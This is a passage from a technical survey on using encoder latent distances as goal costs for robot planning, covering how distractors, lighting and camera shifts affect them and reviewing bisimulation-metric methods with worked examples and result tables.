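Frozen features often give a poor measure of exact position. In the simulated reaching tasks of Terver and colleagues, an arm that relied on images alone got close to its goal and then swung back and forth around it. They explain that small movements near the goal hardly change the latent. Adding the robot's own position readings to the world model and the cost helped consistently:

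L = L_vis + 0.1 L_prop

L_vis is the distance between the image latents, and L_prop is the distance between the encoded position readings. These readings locate the arm precisely but don't show where a puck is. Cui and colleagues likewise say that their method doesn't suit goals defined by location.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that raw I-JEPA and DINOv2 distances often guide a planner well near the goal. This is consistent with the swinging-arm result, because "near" in their mazes means the surrounding area, while the arm failed over the last small movements. Farther away, both distances could favour a position on the wrong side of a wall. A small trained adapter on top of I-JEPA largely corrected this.

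Ko and colleagues provide a case where pixels did better than DINO. After a failed attempt, their system generates several new plans as videos and chooses the one least similar to the plans that failed. In one task, a brick has to slide down a slope with unknown friction and stop at a line. In the other, the lid of a box has to be either lifted or slid. With randomly altered backgrounds, the average number of new plans before success was:

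| Distance to failed plans | Brick | Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 1.91 |
| DINO | 5.56 | 1.65 |
| Pixels | 4.89 | 1.79 |
| DINO, background masked out | 5.54 | 1.65 |
| Pixels, background masked out | 4.53 | 1.65 |

Ko and colleagues suggest that DINO discards fine spatial detail that matters for the brick. But a simple regression on DINOv2 features from videos of the brick explained 84% of the variance in its friction, which is visible only in how the brick moves. The features therefore contained useful detail about the motion, and the distance may have given it too little weight. The evidence is indirect because the system measured distance to failed plans rather than to a goal. In the main tests, which did not alter the backgrounds, the choice of distance made little difference.

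Similarity can also stay nearly flat during an attempt because most of the picture doesn't change. Suppose the cosine similarity rises from 0.95 to 0.97 over a task, while shadows and arm movements shift it by 0.01 in either direction. The narrow range alone doesn't affect CEM, but these shifts can reverse the order of two candidates. Cui and colleagues saw a related problem in simulated table assembly, where CLIP similarity to pictures of the intermediate stages didn't show clearly when the robot had completed each stage.

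With text goals, the encoder can respond to the wrong feature of the scene. On four of six tasks in the kitchen test by Cui and colleagues, the images that CLIP ranked highest for the text goal showed the finished task less often than randomly chosen images would have. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't tell a humanoid with crossed arms from one that was simply standing, because the two look much alike. The version of the agent they selected, which had the highest CLIP reward over four training runs, never held the crossed-arms pose for half of an attempt.

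## Distractors, changing backgrounds and camera position

Between taking the goal photograph and running the robot, the light can change, someone can leave a mug on the table, or the camera can slip by a few degrees. Any of these can change the latent distance even though the puck is still just as far from its goal.

### The task part and the rest

Suppose that some coordinates of the latent, u, depend only on the task, and the others, v, depend only on everything else in view. The squared Euclidean distance then splits into two sums:

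||e(s) − e(g)||² = ||u − u_g||² + ||v − v_g||²

The first is the task part and the second is the irrelevant part. Plan A pushes the puck most of the way to its goal, which reduces the task part from 4 to 1. Plan B doesn't touch the puck, so the task part stays at 4.

| Situation | Plan A | Plan B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else differs from the photo | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 + 0 = 4 | A |
| New tablecloth | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 + 9 = 13 | A |
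| Moving distractor | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | B |
| Misplaced mug, which plan B puts back | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 + 0 = 4 | B |

The tablecloth adds the same constant to both plans' squared distances, so CEM still chooses the same plan. A policy learner that uses the unsquared distance as its reward gets a weaker signal, because the gap between the two plans shrinks from 1 to 0.44. Any rule that counts a goal as reached below a fixed distance can fail completely, because the squared distance never drops below 9.

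The moving distractor adds a different amount each time. If the amounts added to the two plans are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3, plan B looks better 24% of the time. This applies to an agent that compares views from separate attempts. A planner compares predictions instead, and a perfect world model would predict the same distractor motion for every plan, which again adds only a constant. The added amount differs between plans again if the predicted distractor motion varies with the robot's actions, for example because the two happened to be correlated in the training data.

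Putting the mug back raises the robot's reward by 9, while pushing the puck, the actual task, raises it by only 3. With enough time the robot could do both, so the mug does the most harm when plans are short or the learner settles for the first large gain. The most common distractor of this kind is the robot's own arm.

Real encoders rarely keep the two parts in separate coordinates. If the tablecloth shifts every latent of the current scene by a fixed vector b, the squared distance becomes

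||e(s) − e(g)||² + 2b·(e(s) − e(g)) + ||b||²

The last term is constant, but the middle one depends on where the puck is. Suppose b = (1, 3) and a puck d centimetres past its goal shifts the first coordinate by d. The squared distance is then (d + 1)² + 9, which is smallest when the puck stops 1 cm short of its goal.

### Static backgrounds

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), an early benchmark for these problems, adds video backgrounds, colour changes and camera position changes to a standard set of simulated control tasks. The reinforcement learning methods of the time performed poorly on it, and combining the variations did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. The agents learned from task rewards, so the benchmark tested their policies and not distances to a goal image.

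Recent tests of planners do use such distances. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an encoder based on bisimulation metrics, measured how new backgrounds affect DINO-WM in a maze. DINO-WM reached 80% of goals with the training background and between 48% and 72% with four altered ones. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the success rate of DINO-WM trained on only 1,000 samples fell from 48% to about 14% after a large colour change. Each condition had only 50 trials, so small differences mean little.

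Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, changed one colour at a time on Push-T. They compared DINO-WM with LeWorldModel, whose encoder learns together with its world model:

| Changed colour | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Background | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Pusher | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| Block | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| Target marker | 14.0% | 20.0% |

The starts and goals came from random movements, which made the task harder even without changes. With starts and goals from expert demonstrations, both models succeeded more than 90% of the time.

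Adding the same constant to every plan's score would not have changed CEM's ranking, so the new background must also have disturbed how the encoder represented the task or how the world model predicted it. LeWorldModel performed much better with green backgrounds than with red, blue or purple ones. Maes and colleagues suggest that this is because the target marker in the training images is green, and that the model relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task.

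### Lighting and colour

The table also shows that LeWorldModel depends heavily on the colours of individual objects, although these colours don't affect how the block moves. DINO-WM's success rate changed little, but it was much lower to begin with.

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) varied the lighting in a task where a simulated arm moves a cube. One of their models represents the scene as a few slots, each meant to hold one object, computed from frozen DINOv3 features. Its success rate was about 73% in the unaltered trials and stayed close to that when they halved the light or raised it by more than half. DINO-WM's success rate was similarly stable.

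Some changes of appearance are relevant, however. On Push-T, every model in the study failed when the shape of an object changed, because objects with different shapes respond differently to a push. A distance that ignored shape would leave out information needed for planning.

How much a change alters the pixels is a poor guide to how much it harms an agent. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) changed the lighting and the sky in simulated houses. The two changes shifted the distribution of colours by similarly small amounts, on average 5.6 grey levels for lighting and 5.4 for sky, but affected the agents differently. New lighting acted like a change in brightness, while a new sky also changed the colour balance indoors, shifting red by 17.5 levels and blue by only 2.9 in one house.

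### Moving objects

Toso and colleagues also added coloured dots that moved without touching anything. DINO-WM's success rate barely changed in the maze (80% to 78%) but fell from 48% to 12% on Push-T. The tests differed in both the task and the amount of training data, so either could explain the contrast.

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, measured how far a moving object shifts the latent itself. In each map of a small grid world, they combined four paths of the agent with four paths of an independently moving ball, which gave 16 recordings and let them change one path while holding the other fixed. In LeWorldModel's latents, the ball caused 0.38 times as much variation as the agent. The ratio for other vehicles was 0.49 in one driving simulator and 0.09 in another.

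They then trained a small network to keep the agent's contribution and suppress the ball's, which cut the ratio in the grid world from 0.38 to 0.02. If the ball were the main obstacle to planning, a latent of this kind should have helped a lot. The success rates in the grid world suggest otherwise:

| Representation | CEM | Planner with task readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Full latent | 13.6% | 78.8% |
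| Agent's part only | 12.7% | 75.3% |
| Full latent plus separated parts | 19.2% | 82.4% |

The second planner searches for the shortest path instead of relying on latent distance. It uses networks trained on labelled positions to read out the agent's pose, the goal and the walls. Most of the improvement comes from this change, although the extra labels make it a comparison between whole systems. Removing the irrelevant part of a latent distance does not make the rest reflect the route to the goal.

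The driving results support this. CEM succeeded about 90% of the time with the full latent in both simulators, even though the irrelevant share was highest in one of them. The goals there were only 25 recorded steps away, and coming within 5 metres of them counted as success.

### Objects that look like the target

A dot or a tablecloth looks different from the puck, but Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, studied distractors that look and move like the target. They cut moving objects out of other recordings of the same task, recoloured them and pasted them into the images. The underlying task did not change, and the robot could not touch the copies. They tested nine levels, from zero to eight copies per image, and the goal image contained as many copies as the test images.

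The three tasks were moving a ball between two rooms, Push-T and the cube task. The table compares LeWorldModel, a model that compresses frozen DINOv2 features into 192 numbers, and Shen and colleagues' own model, ConfigWM. "Clean" means that the world model trained without distractors, and "matched" means that it trained with the number used in the test:

| Task and model | No distractors | One, clean | One, matched | Eight, clean | Eight, matched |
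|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms: LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 72.7% | 64.0% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Rooms: DINOv2 | 98.0% | 47.3% | 93.3% | 40.7% | 52.7% |
| Rooms: ConfigWM | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| Push-T: LeWorldModel | 81.3% | 22.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| Push-T: DINOv2 | 58.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Push-T: ConfigWM | 49.3% | 41.3% | 46.7% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| Cube: LeWorldModel | 80.7% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 44.7% | 52.7% |
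| Cube: DINOv2 | 81.3% | 54.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Cube: ConfigWM | 83.3% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 68.7% | 68.0% |

Random actions succeed about 30% of the time in the rooms, 4% on Push-T and 53% on the cube task. By this baseline, LeWorldModel performed at chance on Push-T when it was trained and tested with one extra block. Training with distractors made its results worse, possibly because its objective is to predict the next latent, which includes the second block's movement, and nothing in that objective marks one block as the target.

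The cube results are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues arranged the scenes in a grid to fit several arms into one image, which shrank the relevant scene to a quarter or a ninth of the image. Some of the drop from zero distractors to one may come from this new layout.

ConfigWM adds a short phrase to the goal image, such as "red ball". Its encoder receives a cluttered view and the phrase, and learns to output the DINOv2 features of the same view with only the named object present. The planner then uses the ordinary squared distance between these latents. When Shen and colleagues gave ConfigWM the name of another object in the scene, average success with distractors fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% achieved by random actions.

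ConfigWM requires someone to specify which object matters, as well as pairs of cluttered and clean images for training. The encoder had seen such pairs at every level, so none of the results, including the "clean" ones, test it on unfamiliar clutter. On Push-T without distractors, ConfigWM did worse than plain DINOv2 features (49.3% against 58.7%), possibly because the filter removes some useful detail.

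### Camera position

A moved camera doesn't fit the split into two parts, because it changes how the puck's position appears in the image. With a 45-degree field of view and images 224 pixels wide, turning the camera by 5 degrees shifts the centre of the image by about 24 pixels, more than the width of a DINOv2 patch. If the table is 1 metre away, a robot that makes the new view match the old goal image would leave the puck about 9 cm from where it belongs. The problem is smaller if the moved camera also takes the goal image, because the two images then line up.

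Nazirjonov and colleagues turned the camera by 5 degrees in the cube task, where success means placing the cube within 4 cm of its goal. LeWorldModel's success rate fell close to the 48% that random actions achieved in their version of the task. It had solved 72% of unaltered trials in tests by Maes and colleagues. DINO-WM and the slot-based model stayed near their success rates on unaltered trials, which suggests that features from large-scale pretraining are robust to small camera rotations.

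The camera's position can also cause errors in the world model's predictions. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which introduced V-JEPA 2-AC, describes this as a limitation of the system. The actions are movements along axes fixed to the robot's base, but the model receives no information about where the camera is. It has to infer the direction of these axes from the image, and the base is often out of view. In tests with different camera positions, the inferred axes rotated with the camera. An error of 20 degrees would put the end of a 10 cm movement about 3.5 cm from its predicted position. For the robot experiments, the researchers tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked well, so the success rates don't show how the planner would perform with a camera in an arbitrary place.

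An older approach trains the encoder to ignore the viewpoint. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2018) filmed the same events with two cameras. Let a be the latent of a frame from one camera, p that of the frame the other camera took at the same moment, and n that of a frame from the first camera at a different moment. Training minimises

max(0, ||a − p||² − ||a − n||² + m)

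where m is a margin. Frames a and n share a viewpoint and a background, and a and p share only the state of the scene. The loss is zero once the simultaneous frames are closer together than the other pair by at least m. The distance to a video of a person then served as the reward for a real robot, which learned to pour.

The method assumes synchronised cameras during training and treats whatever changes over time as relevant, so it doesn't remove moving distractors. A person walking past in the background appears in both views and helps to distinguish one moment from another, so training encourages the encoder to represent them. Details that only one camera can see, such as a small object behind the arm, tend to be missing from the representation.

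*Structured 4D Latent Predictive Model for Robot Planning* (2026) instead builds a 3D latent from several cameras, which represents an object's position in space as well as in the image. The paper tests the method with camera rotations of 5 and 10 degrees. The method needs four cameras when the robot acts. A learned network picks the actions, so the results provide little evidence about latent distance as a planning cost.

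### Encoding what differs from the first view

RIG's autoencoder has to store the whole scene in its latent, including the colour of the table. Context-conditioned RIG, the method of *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, gives both the encoder and the decoder the first view of the attempt, s₀. Training maximises

E[log p(s|z, s₀)] − β · KL(q(z|s, s₀) || p(z))

The decoder can copy the table's colour from s₀. Storing it in z as well would increase the KL penalty without improving the reconstruction, so z tends to contain only what has changed since the attempt began. Imagined goals also become more realistic, because the algorithm draws z from the prior and combines it with the current s₀, which produces new arrangements of the objects actually on the table.

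This works well when scenes differ between attempts but stay fixed within each one. It assumes that the goal image shows the same scene as s₀. If someone changes the tablecloth after taking the goal photograph, the new cloth appears in s₀ and the old one appears in the goal image. The encoder then treats the cloth as something that has to change, and the constant from the first example returns. Objects that move during an attempt also stay in z, whether or not they matter.

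### Augmentation and masks

Augmentation randomly alters the training images without changing the task, so the altered features stop being useful for prediction. Toso and colleagues changed the background in 40% of DINO-WM's training data for the maze. The model then reached 82% of goals with the original background and did no worse with a slight colour change or a mild gradient. It reached 64% with a strong gradient that the training data didn't cover.

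The designer must know in advance which features are irrelevant. Randomizing colours is harmless if there is only one block, but it removes the information needed to push the red block and leave the blue one. Randomly shifting the image obscures exact positions, which may be why it hurt performance with small objects in tests by Morihira and colleagues.

Masks remove the background more directly. *Mask World Model* (2026) tested them on a real robot with four tasks, such as putting a book on a shelf, and 20 trials per task and condition. The robot succeeded in 56.3% of trials under changed lighting and 42.5% with objects in new colours. A mask keeps an object's outline and position but drops its colour and texture, so it can't represent a goal like turning a cube red side up. If the mask covers only the target, it also removes obstacles the robot has to avoid. When a scene contains several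 similar objects, the method still needs a way to choose which one to mask.

### Keeping only what actions affect

The robot can't change the weather outside the window or the programme on a television. An encoder can learn to ignore such things by training with an inverse model, a network that guesses the action from the views before and after it:

â = h(e(s_t), e(s_{t+1}))

An encoder trained to predict which action the agent took between two observations doesn't need to represent the picture on a television in the background, because the picture doesn't help with the prediction. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used such features, and its agent still explored well when white noise filled 40% of its view.

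The drawback is serious for a goal distance. The arm's movement alone usually reveals the action, so the encoder can predict it perfectly without representing the puck.

In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) predict the first action from two views that are several steps apart. This makes the encoder more likely to keep objects whose positions reflect earlier actions. Their guarantee covers the part of the world the agent can control, assuming that this part behaves deterministically. The mug would stay in the latent because the robot can move it. The guarantee doesn't cover things that matter but lie outside the robot's control. For example, a robot that has to place a part on a moving conveyor belt needs the belt's position, but the latent may leave it out.

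Labels can specify more exactly what the latent should keep. *PhyLatent* (2026) ties its latents to physical quantities such as positions. On the cube task, it beat LeWorldModel by 18 percentage points with changed backgrounds and by 20 with changed textures. But in the two-room task, the same changes sharply reduced its success. The labels there covered only the agent's position and did not constrain how the latent encoded the rest of the scene.

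## Bisimulation metrics

Rewards, like labels, can specify what a latent should keep. Under a bisimulation metric, two views are close if they have similar immediate rewards and lead to similar futures, however different they look. A new tablecloth affects neither, so it shouldn't change the latent.

### From equivalence to distance

Bisimulation, a concept from computer science, is a strict test of whether two states are equivalent. Two states pass if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. The test is too brittle for continuous states, because a reward difference of 0.001 separates two states as completely as a difference of 1.

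*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. In the form later used for continuous states, it is

d(s_i, s_j) = max_a [(1 − c) |R(s_i, a) − R(s_j, a)| + c W₁(P(·|s_i, a), P(·|s_j, a))]

Here R is the reward, P(·|s, a) is the probability distribution over next states, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future.

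W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Turning one distribution over next states into the other means moving probability between states. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels, and W₁ is the smallest possible total. Suppose an action always leads from s_i to state A, but leads from s_j to A only 70% of the time and to B otherwise. If A and B are 2 apart, 0.3 of the probability has to move a distance of 2, so W₁ is 0.6. If each state has only one possible successor, W₁ is the distance between the two successors.

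The distance that probability mass travels between states is measured by d itself, so the definition is recursive. The metric can be computed by starting with d = 0 for every pair of states and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most c < 1, so the values converge.

The maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous. It also separates two states because of actions that no sensible agent would take. In 2020, Pablo Samuel Castro proposed an on-policy version, which considers only the behaviour of a given policy π:

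d_π(s_i, s_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ W₁(P_π(·|s_i), P_π(·|s_j))

Here r_i is the expected reward in s_i under the policy.

### A corridor in two colours

Consider a corridor of three cells whose walls stay either red or blue throughout an attempt. The agent always moves right and stays in cell 3 once it gets there. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.5. The goal image shows cell 3 with red walls.

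- **Cell 3:** With blue walls, the reward is the same as in the goal image and the agent stays put in both. The distance satisfies d = 0 + 0.5d, so it is 0.
- **Cell 2:** The rewards differ by 1, and the next cell is cell 3, which is at distance 0. The distance is 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.
- **Cell 1:** The rewards differ by 1, and the next cell is cell 2. The distance is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

The distances are the same for both colours, although repainting the walls would change most of the pixels.

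The discounted returns from the three cells are 0.5, 1 and 2, so here each distance equals the shortfall in return from the goal. In general, the on-policy distance is never smaller than the difference in return. A small distance to the goal view therefore guarantees that the current state is nearly as good as the goal under this reward and policy.

In the corridor, a cell k steps from the goal is at a distance of 2(1 − 0.5^k) from it. This distance levels off far from the goal, as VIP's latent distance does, so it barely distinguishes between faraway cells.

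The metric can also merge places that an agent would need to distinguish for another task. If the corridor had five cells with the reward in the middle, and the agent always moved towards the middle, the two end cells would be at distance 0 from each other. That is harmless for this reward, but a goal image of the left end would be indistinguishable from one of the right end.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

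Camera images are too numerous for computing the metric pair by pair. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, instead train an encoder whose L1 distances approximate it. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes two stored views and minimises

(||e(s_i) − e(s_j)||₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j))²

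P̂_i is a Gaussian distribution over the next latent, which a learned dynamics model predicts from e(s_i) and the action. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared travel distances. For Gaussians with means μ and covariances Σ it has an exact formula:

W₂² = ||μ_i − μ_j||² + ||Σ_i^½ − Σ_j^½||²

The encoder update treats this term as a fixed target. In the corridor, suppose the encoder places cells 1 and 3 at a distance of 2, and the model predicts successors that are 1 apart. The target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so training moves the two latents closer together.

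The training loop is as follows:

1. The policy picks an action from the current latent, and the algorithm stores the view, action, next view and reward.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps and pairs it with a shuffled copy of itself.
3. It updates the policy and Q-function with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Errors in the Q-function also adjust the encoder.
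4. It updates the encoder with the loss above.
5. It updates the dynamics model to predict the next latent.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated control tasks with three kinds of background. With plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstruction generally did best. With drifting coloured circles, DBC's results held steady while those of other methods began to fall. With natural videos, DBC did substantially better than all the other methods. An encoder trained with the circles also worked with the videos.

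In a driving simulator with 20 other vehicles on a highway, DBC drove an average of 179 metres, compared with 123 for SAC trained directly on images and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and next latents. But DBC's crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's, and each method had only three training runs.

These agents all learned from task rewards, so the tests didn't measure distance to a goal image. Zhang and colleagues prove that the encoder transfers to a new reward if that reward depends only on factors that also influenced the original one. An encoder trained on walking worked for standing and running. They don't expect it to work for picking up objects, because a walking reward doesn't depend on the objects. An agent that receives arbitrary goal images can't rely on the rewards sharing the same factors, since each image defines a different reward.

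### Comparing tasks

Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, handle many goals by comparing pairs of a state and a goal. The reward is 1 if the next state is the goal and 0 otherwise, and the distance between two pairs is

d(s_i, g_i; s_j, g_j) = |R_i − R_j| + γ W₂(P_i, P_j)

Closing a red drawer on the left and closing a blue one on the right can then count as the same task.

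The method, goal-conditioned bisimulation (GCB), trains two encoders. The first, φ(s, g), takes in a pair and learns from a loss like DBC's. The second, ψ, takes in one view at a time and learns to satisfy

ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g) − φ(g, g)

The pair (g, g) is a task that is already complete, so the latent distance between the current view and the goal image approximates the bisimulation distance between the remaining task and a finished one. If the robot reaches the goal in k steps and stays there, that distance is (1 − γ^(k−1))/(1 − γ). The exponent is k − 1 because the step into the goal already earns the reward. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues list the dependence on step counts as a limitation because it separates similar tasks of different lengths, but it is an advantage when the metric is used to measure distance to a goal.

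The second encoder also lets a user specify a goal by analogy. The user can show a drawer before and after closing, and the agent applies that change, φ(s_a, g_a), to its own scene.

The tests used simulated drawers and a button, with up to four irrelevant objects in the scene and sometimes a video behind it. The training data came from a noisy expert that reached its goals about 80% of the time. Success rates over five runs were:

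| Encoder | Drawer | Drawer, video | Button and drawer | Button and drawer, video | Analogy | Analogy, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCB | 53.3% | 44.8% | 44.0% | 32.2% | 40.3% | 30.3% |
| Pair encoder only | 26.9% | 26.1% | 35.8% | 25.5% | – | – |
| VAE | 46.3% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 11.5% | 28.0% | 11.2% |
| Context-conditioned VAE | 44.3% | 23.1% | 45.2% | 22.5% | 23.4% | 9.5% |
| No representation learning | 48.3% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 13.6% | 13.2% | 12.1% |

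The VAE did better than GCB on the button and drawer task without the video, but not with it. Adding the video cut the VAE's successes by more than three quarters and GCB's by about a quarter. These results don't show how well the distance would work as a reward or planning cost, because the latents were used as the policy's input and the reward stayed binary.

### Doing without the reward

Using a bisimulation metric to compare views with a goal image can be circular, because the metric needs a reward and the latent distance is supposed to supply it. Training with the latent distance as the reward doesn't solve this. If an encoder gives every view the same latent, the reward is 0 everywhere, so the bisimulation distances are all 0 too. The encoder then meets its training target even though it can't distinguish any view from the goal.

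GCB avoids the circle because its binary reward doesn't depend on latent distance. Hindsight relabelling can supply such rewards from stored steps.

JEPA-Bisim, the method of Toso and colleagues, drops the reward. It adds a small trainable encoder on top of frozen DINOv2 features, reducing each patch vector from 384 numbers to 32. Let w and w′ be the resulting latents of two views, and T the world model's prediction of the next latent. The bisimulation loss is

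(||w − w′|| − γ ||T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)||)²

The planner then runs CEM on the squared distance to the goal's latent.

Toso and colleagues leave out the reward, arguing that similar transitions are enough to define equivalence and that a reward would tie the model to one task. But *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) proves that no on-policy distance can exceed the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 0 without a reward term. In the corridor, the distances of 1.5 and 1 would both become 0. Toso and colleagues also prove a bound on differences in planning cost, but it assumes that the encoder's error is no larger than the metric. When the metric is 0, only an encoder that gives every view the same latent satisfies this assumption.

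The world model's prediction loss doesn't prevent collapse either, because a constant latent is easy to predict. A third loss is needed to prevent this by requiring a minimum variance in the latents. Toso and colleagues found that the direction in which the frozen features vary most mainly reflects the background, so after a warm-up period they exempt the leading direction from this requirement. The method's robustness to backgrounds therefore depends partly on an assumption about where the encoder represents them.

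The combination worked well in practice. The table compares its success rates with DINO-WM's on the same tests. For Push-T, both models had the same small amount of training data.

| Change at test time | Maze: DINO-WM | Maze: JEPA-Bisim | Push-T: DINO-WM | Push-T: JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 78% | 48% | 36% |
| Slight colour change | 72% | 80% | 38% | 36% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 76% | 38% | 36% |
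| Large colour change | 56% | 86% | 14% | 32% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 78% | 24% | 32% |
| Moving dots | 78% | 82% | 12% | 30% |

JEPA-Bisim's success rate hardly depends on the background, but on Push-T it starts 12 points lower. Discarding detail may have caused this gap, although with only 50 trials it could also be chance. The pretrained features also contribute a lot. When Toso and colleagues trained the whole encoder from scratch with their method, success in the maze fell from 68% to about 26% after a large colour change.

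They also trained a reward predictor as a check. Its error quickly fell to almost zero in the maze, and they conclude that rewards would have added little. But a reward that is easy to predict can still separate states, as the reward in the corridor does.

Actions can take the place of rewards. Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, use GCB's pair encoder with the target

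||a_i − a_j||₁ + γ ||φ(s′_i, g_i) − φ(s′_j, g_j)||₂

For Abbasfar and colleagues, two state-goal pairs are close if similar movements lead from each state to its goal. This suits their aim of learning skills that carry over to mazes with new layouts. But it changes what the distance means. They point out that their pair encoder contains no information about how long a task takes, and they use only the direction of its output.

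*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases its metric on what the agent can control. The method resembles the multi-step inverse models of Lamb and colleagues but doesn't require choosing a fixed number of steps between observations.

### Sparse rewards

DBC's distances come from differences in reward, so they shrink when rewards are rare and are all 0 until the agent first earns a reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that, with deterministic transitions, the average distance between two states the policy visits is the average difference in their rewards divided by 1 − γ. Suppose one state in 1,000 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Two random states then differ in reward about 0.2% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the average distance is 0.2, while the largest possible is 100.

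Goal-reaching rewards are usually sparse in this way. The problem affected GCB's tests less because the expert supplied many successes. An agent that starts with random movements doesn't have this advantage.

The opposite failure is also possible. If the dynamics model predicts next latents that are farther apart than the current ones, the training target grows and the encoder spreads the latents to match it, which makes the next target even larger.

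Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong saw both problems affect DBC. In one test, the agent had to balance a pole and earned a reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC failed while plain SAC succeeded. They made three changes to DBC:

- They cap the length of the latents, which stops the runaway growth.
- They add a curiosity reward for reaching states that the dynamics model predicts badly, so that rewards differ even before the first success.
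- They add an inverse model, which can't work with a constant latent.

The modified method solved the pole task even with irrelevant noise in the input, where SAC failed. It also clearly beat DBC on two image-based tasks, but plain SAC did slightly better on one of them when there were no distractors. Because of the curiosity reward, the distances no longer reflect the task alone, at least until the agent can predict its surroundings.

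### Dependence on the policy

An on-policy distance describes what the current policy does, which may be very different from what the agent could do. If the agent in the three-cell corridor always moves left from cells 1 and 2, it never earns a reward from either. The distance between them is then 0, even though cell 2 is next to the goal. An encoder trained on this behaviour would discard the difference between the cells, which the agent needs to improve.

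The target also changes whenever the policy does. Zhang and colleagues prove that the metric converges if the policy improves continuously. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that this assumption may be too strong, because the policy depends on the encoder and a collapsed encoder can prevent the policy from improving.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the metric may not ignore the background even when the policy is optimal. For example, suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 one step later. With γ = 0.5, both are worth 1, so a policy that takes the first option when the walls are red and the second when they are blue is optimal. The immediate rewards differ by 1 and the next ones by 2, so the distance between the red and blue views is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The metric ignores the colour if the policy does. The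 original metric of Ferns and colleagues always ignores the colour because it compares the same action in both states, but it is much harder to approximate.

### Gaps in recorded data

Another weakness matters because world models for planning often learn from fixed recordings. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that an encoder can have zero training loss and still learn the wrong distances. Suppose two states both have a reward of 0 and the recordings end at their successors, so no data show what happens next. With γ = 0.5, an encoder can place the successors 6 apart and the original states 3 apart. The loss is 0 because 3 = 0 + 0.5 × 6, even if all four states are equivalent and the true distances are 0.

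The scale of the rewards also matters, because cosine distance can't exceed 2, while bisimulation distances can reach 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Zang and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards to suit the chosen distance. They also replace the squared error with an expectile loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates differently and makes the encoder less likely to overfit to incomplete data. The two changes improved two existing methods, MICo and SimSR, on standard sets of recorded data.

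### Simpler methods do as well

The most damaging evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who compared five metric-learning methods with SAC and DeepMDP, neither of which learns a metric, across 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC was consistently the worst, while SAC and DeepMDP did well. But two metric methods ranked highest, SimSR on most tasks that supplied the true state plus noise and RAP on most image tasks.

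SimSR's lead came largely from two other components, a loss for predicting the next latent and normalisation of the latents. When Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales each latent to a standard mean and spread, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR. On one difficult task, DeepMDP's return rose from 168 to 926, while SimSR's was 885.

To test the metric loss separately, they measured how well an encoder ignores noise. Let P be the average latent distance between views that differ only in the noise, and N the average distance between random views. The denoising factor is

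(N − P)/(N + P)

If P is 1 and N is 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that ignores the noise completely scores 1. Encoders trained only on a metric loss removed some of the noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next latent did.

The comparison also weakens some of the earlier evidence for metrics. Luo and colleagues note that much of that research, including the work on DBC, used greyscale natural videos as backgrounds. In their tests, SAC and DeepMDP performed almost as well with these backgrounds as with plain ones.

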